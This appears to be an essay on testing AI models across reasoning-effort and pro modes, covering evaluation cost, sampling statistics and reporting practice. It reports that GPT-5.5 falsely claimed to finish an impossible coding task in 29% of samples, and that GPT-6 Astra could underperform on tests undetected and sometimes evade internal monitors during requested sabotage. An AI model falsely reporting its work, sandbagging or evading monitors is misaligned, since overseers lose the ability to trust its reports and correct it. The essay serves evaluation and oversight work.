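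**Confirming the mode.** A table of average reasoning tokens would have exposed Gray Swan's mislabelled Claude runs. Developers also make configuration errors when testing their own models. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the original tests. Its change log doesn't specify the error.

Token counts don't detect reasoning that a model writes in its answer, which happens often on open-ended questions. For models whose reasoning can still be turned off, evaluators should also check a sample of answers for visible reasoning.

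**Capability.** Evaluators have to try several settings, including any Pro mode, to find the one that produces the best result, which may not be the one with the highest label. They then have to rerun that setting on new attempts, because it may have scored best by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards call their capability results a lower bound because more prompting, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more. If results level off well before the highest effort level, more reasoning alone is less likely to change the conclusion, but the other methods still might.

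Reporting misbehaviour at a single strong setting isn't enough, because reasoning can make it more or less common. The GPT-5.5 card includes a test in which Apollo Research gave the model an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The card doesn't give the rate at different effort levels, so customers using the model as a coding agent can't tell from it whether changing the setting would reduce false reports.

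Evaluators should also report how well monitors work in each mode. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage it had been asked to do. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If that is right, a monitor's success on long traces would not reliably predict how well it works at low effort.

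**Differences between modes.** To compare modes, evaluators should run the same requests in both and publish an interval for the difference in failure rates, as in the earlier planning example. Separate margins of error for the two rates make it hard to judge whether reasoning changed anything. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for some of Astra's jailbreak results, which is good practice for comparing a model with a fixed standard, but a comparison between modes needs an interval for the difference. Evaluators should publish that interval even when it includes zero, because a small study can fail to detect a large difference.

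Developers should update their reporting when they add a Pro mode or raise a model's maximum effort level, since either change affects what users can get from the model. OpenAI has updated its reporting quickly after other changes. It added information about dots, a set of always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, to the Astra card 26 days after the model's release. When it updated two smaller models in October 2026, it published a new card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception.

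If developers change the default mode, they only need to recalculate the usage-weighted rate, because the existing results for each mode still apply. But a new router may send different requests to each mode, so developers should test the complete product with the router running.

### Does testing every mode cost too much?

Testing every mode in full would be expensive, because long agent tasks and expert reviews are already costly in a single mode. OpenAI offers five effort levels for GPT-6.1 Sol, from low to max. If a model offered five levels in both standard and pro mode, evaluators would have ten combinations to test.

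But evaluators don't need to run every test in every combination. They could run the full set at the default setting and the strongest one, then a random tenth of the tests in each of the other eight. If every combination cost the same, the total would be:

2 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.8 full sets

That is still nearly three times the cost of testing one mode, but much less than ten times. The actual cost would depend on the settings, since lower effort usually uses fewer tokens and pro mode uses more.

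The smaller samples must be large enough to detect a problem. If a mode has a true failure rate *f*, the chance that *n* independent tests find no failures is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, evaluators need about 59 tests if the true rate is 5% and about 299 if it is 1%. With a sample of 60 requests, they can therefore find that a mode is much worse than expected, but they can't show that failures are rarer than 1%.

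Evaluators who find a high failure rate in a small sample should run a larger test before presenting it as a main finding. Suppose all ten combinations have a true failure rate of 2% and evaluators run 200 tests in each. The worst one will typically show about seven failures, or 3.5%, by chance. Evaluators can avoid exaggerating its failure rate by retesting it on new requests and reporting the second result.

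Evaluators can also skip tests whose results couldn't affect the decision. OpenAI didn't run its hacking competitions on GPT-5.5 Pro because the ordinary model had already reached the top of that test's useful range. If a model crosses a danger threshold in any available mode, the developer can apply the stronger safeguards without testing the other modes for that purpose. But to conclude that a model is below the threshold, the developer needs evidence from the strongest mode, so skipping tests is harder to justify in that case.

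Evaluators should test cheaper models even if they seem less capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including the fastest and cheapest, as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

The cost argument is weakest where the scheme needs no new tests. Evaluators already know which effort level, token limit and number of attempts they used, and their software usually records reasoning tokens for billing. Anthropic must have separate results for each mode to average them, so publishing both would take almost no extra work.
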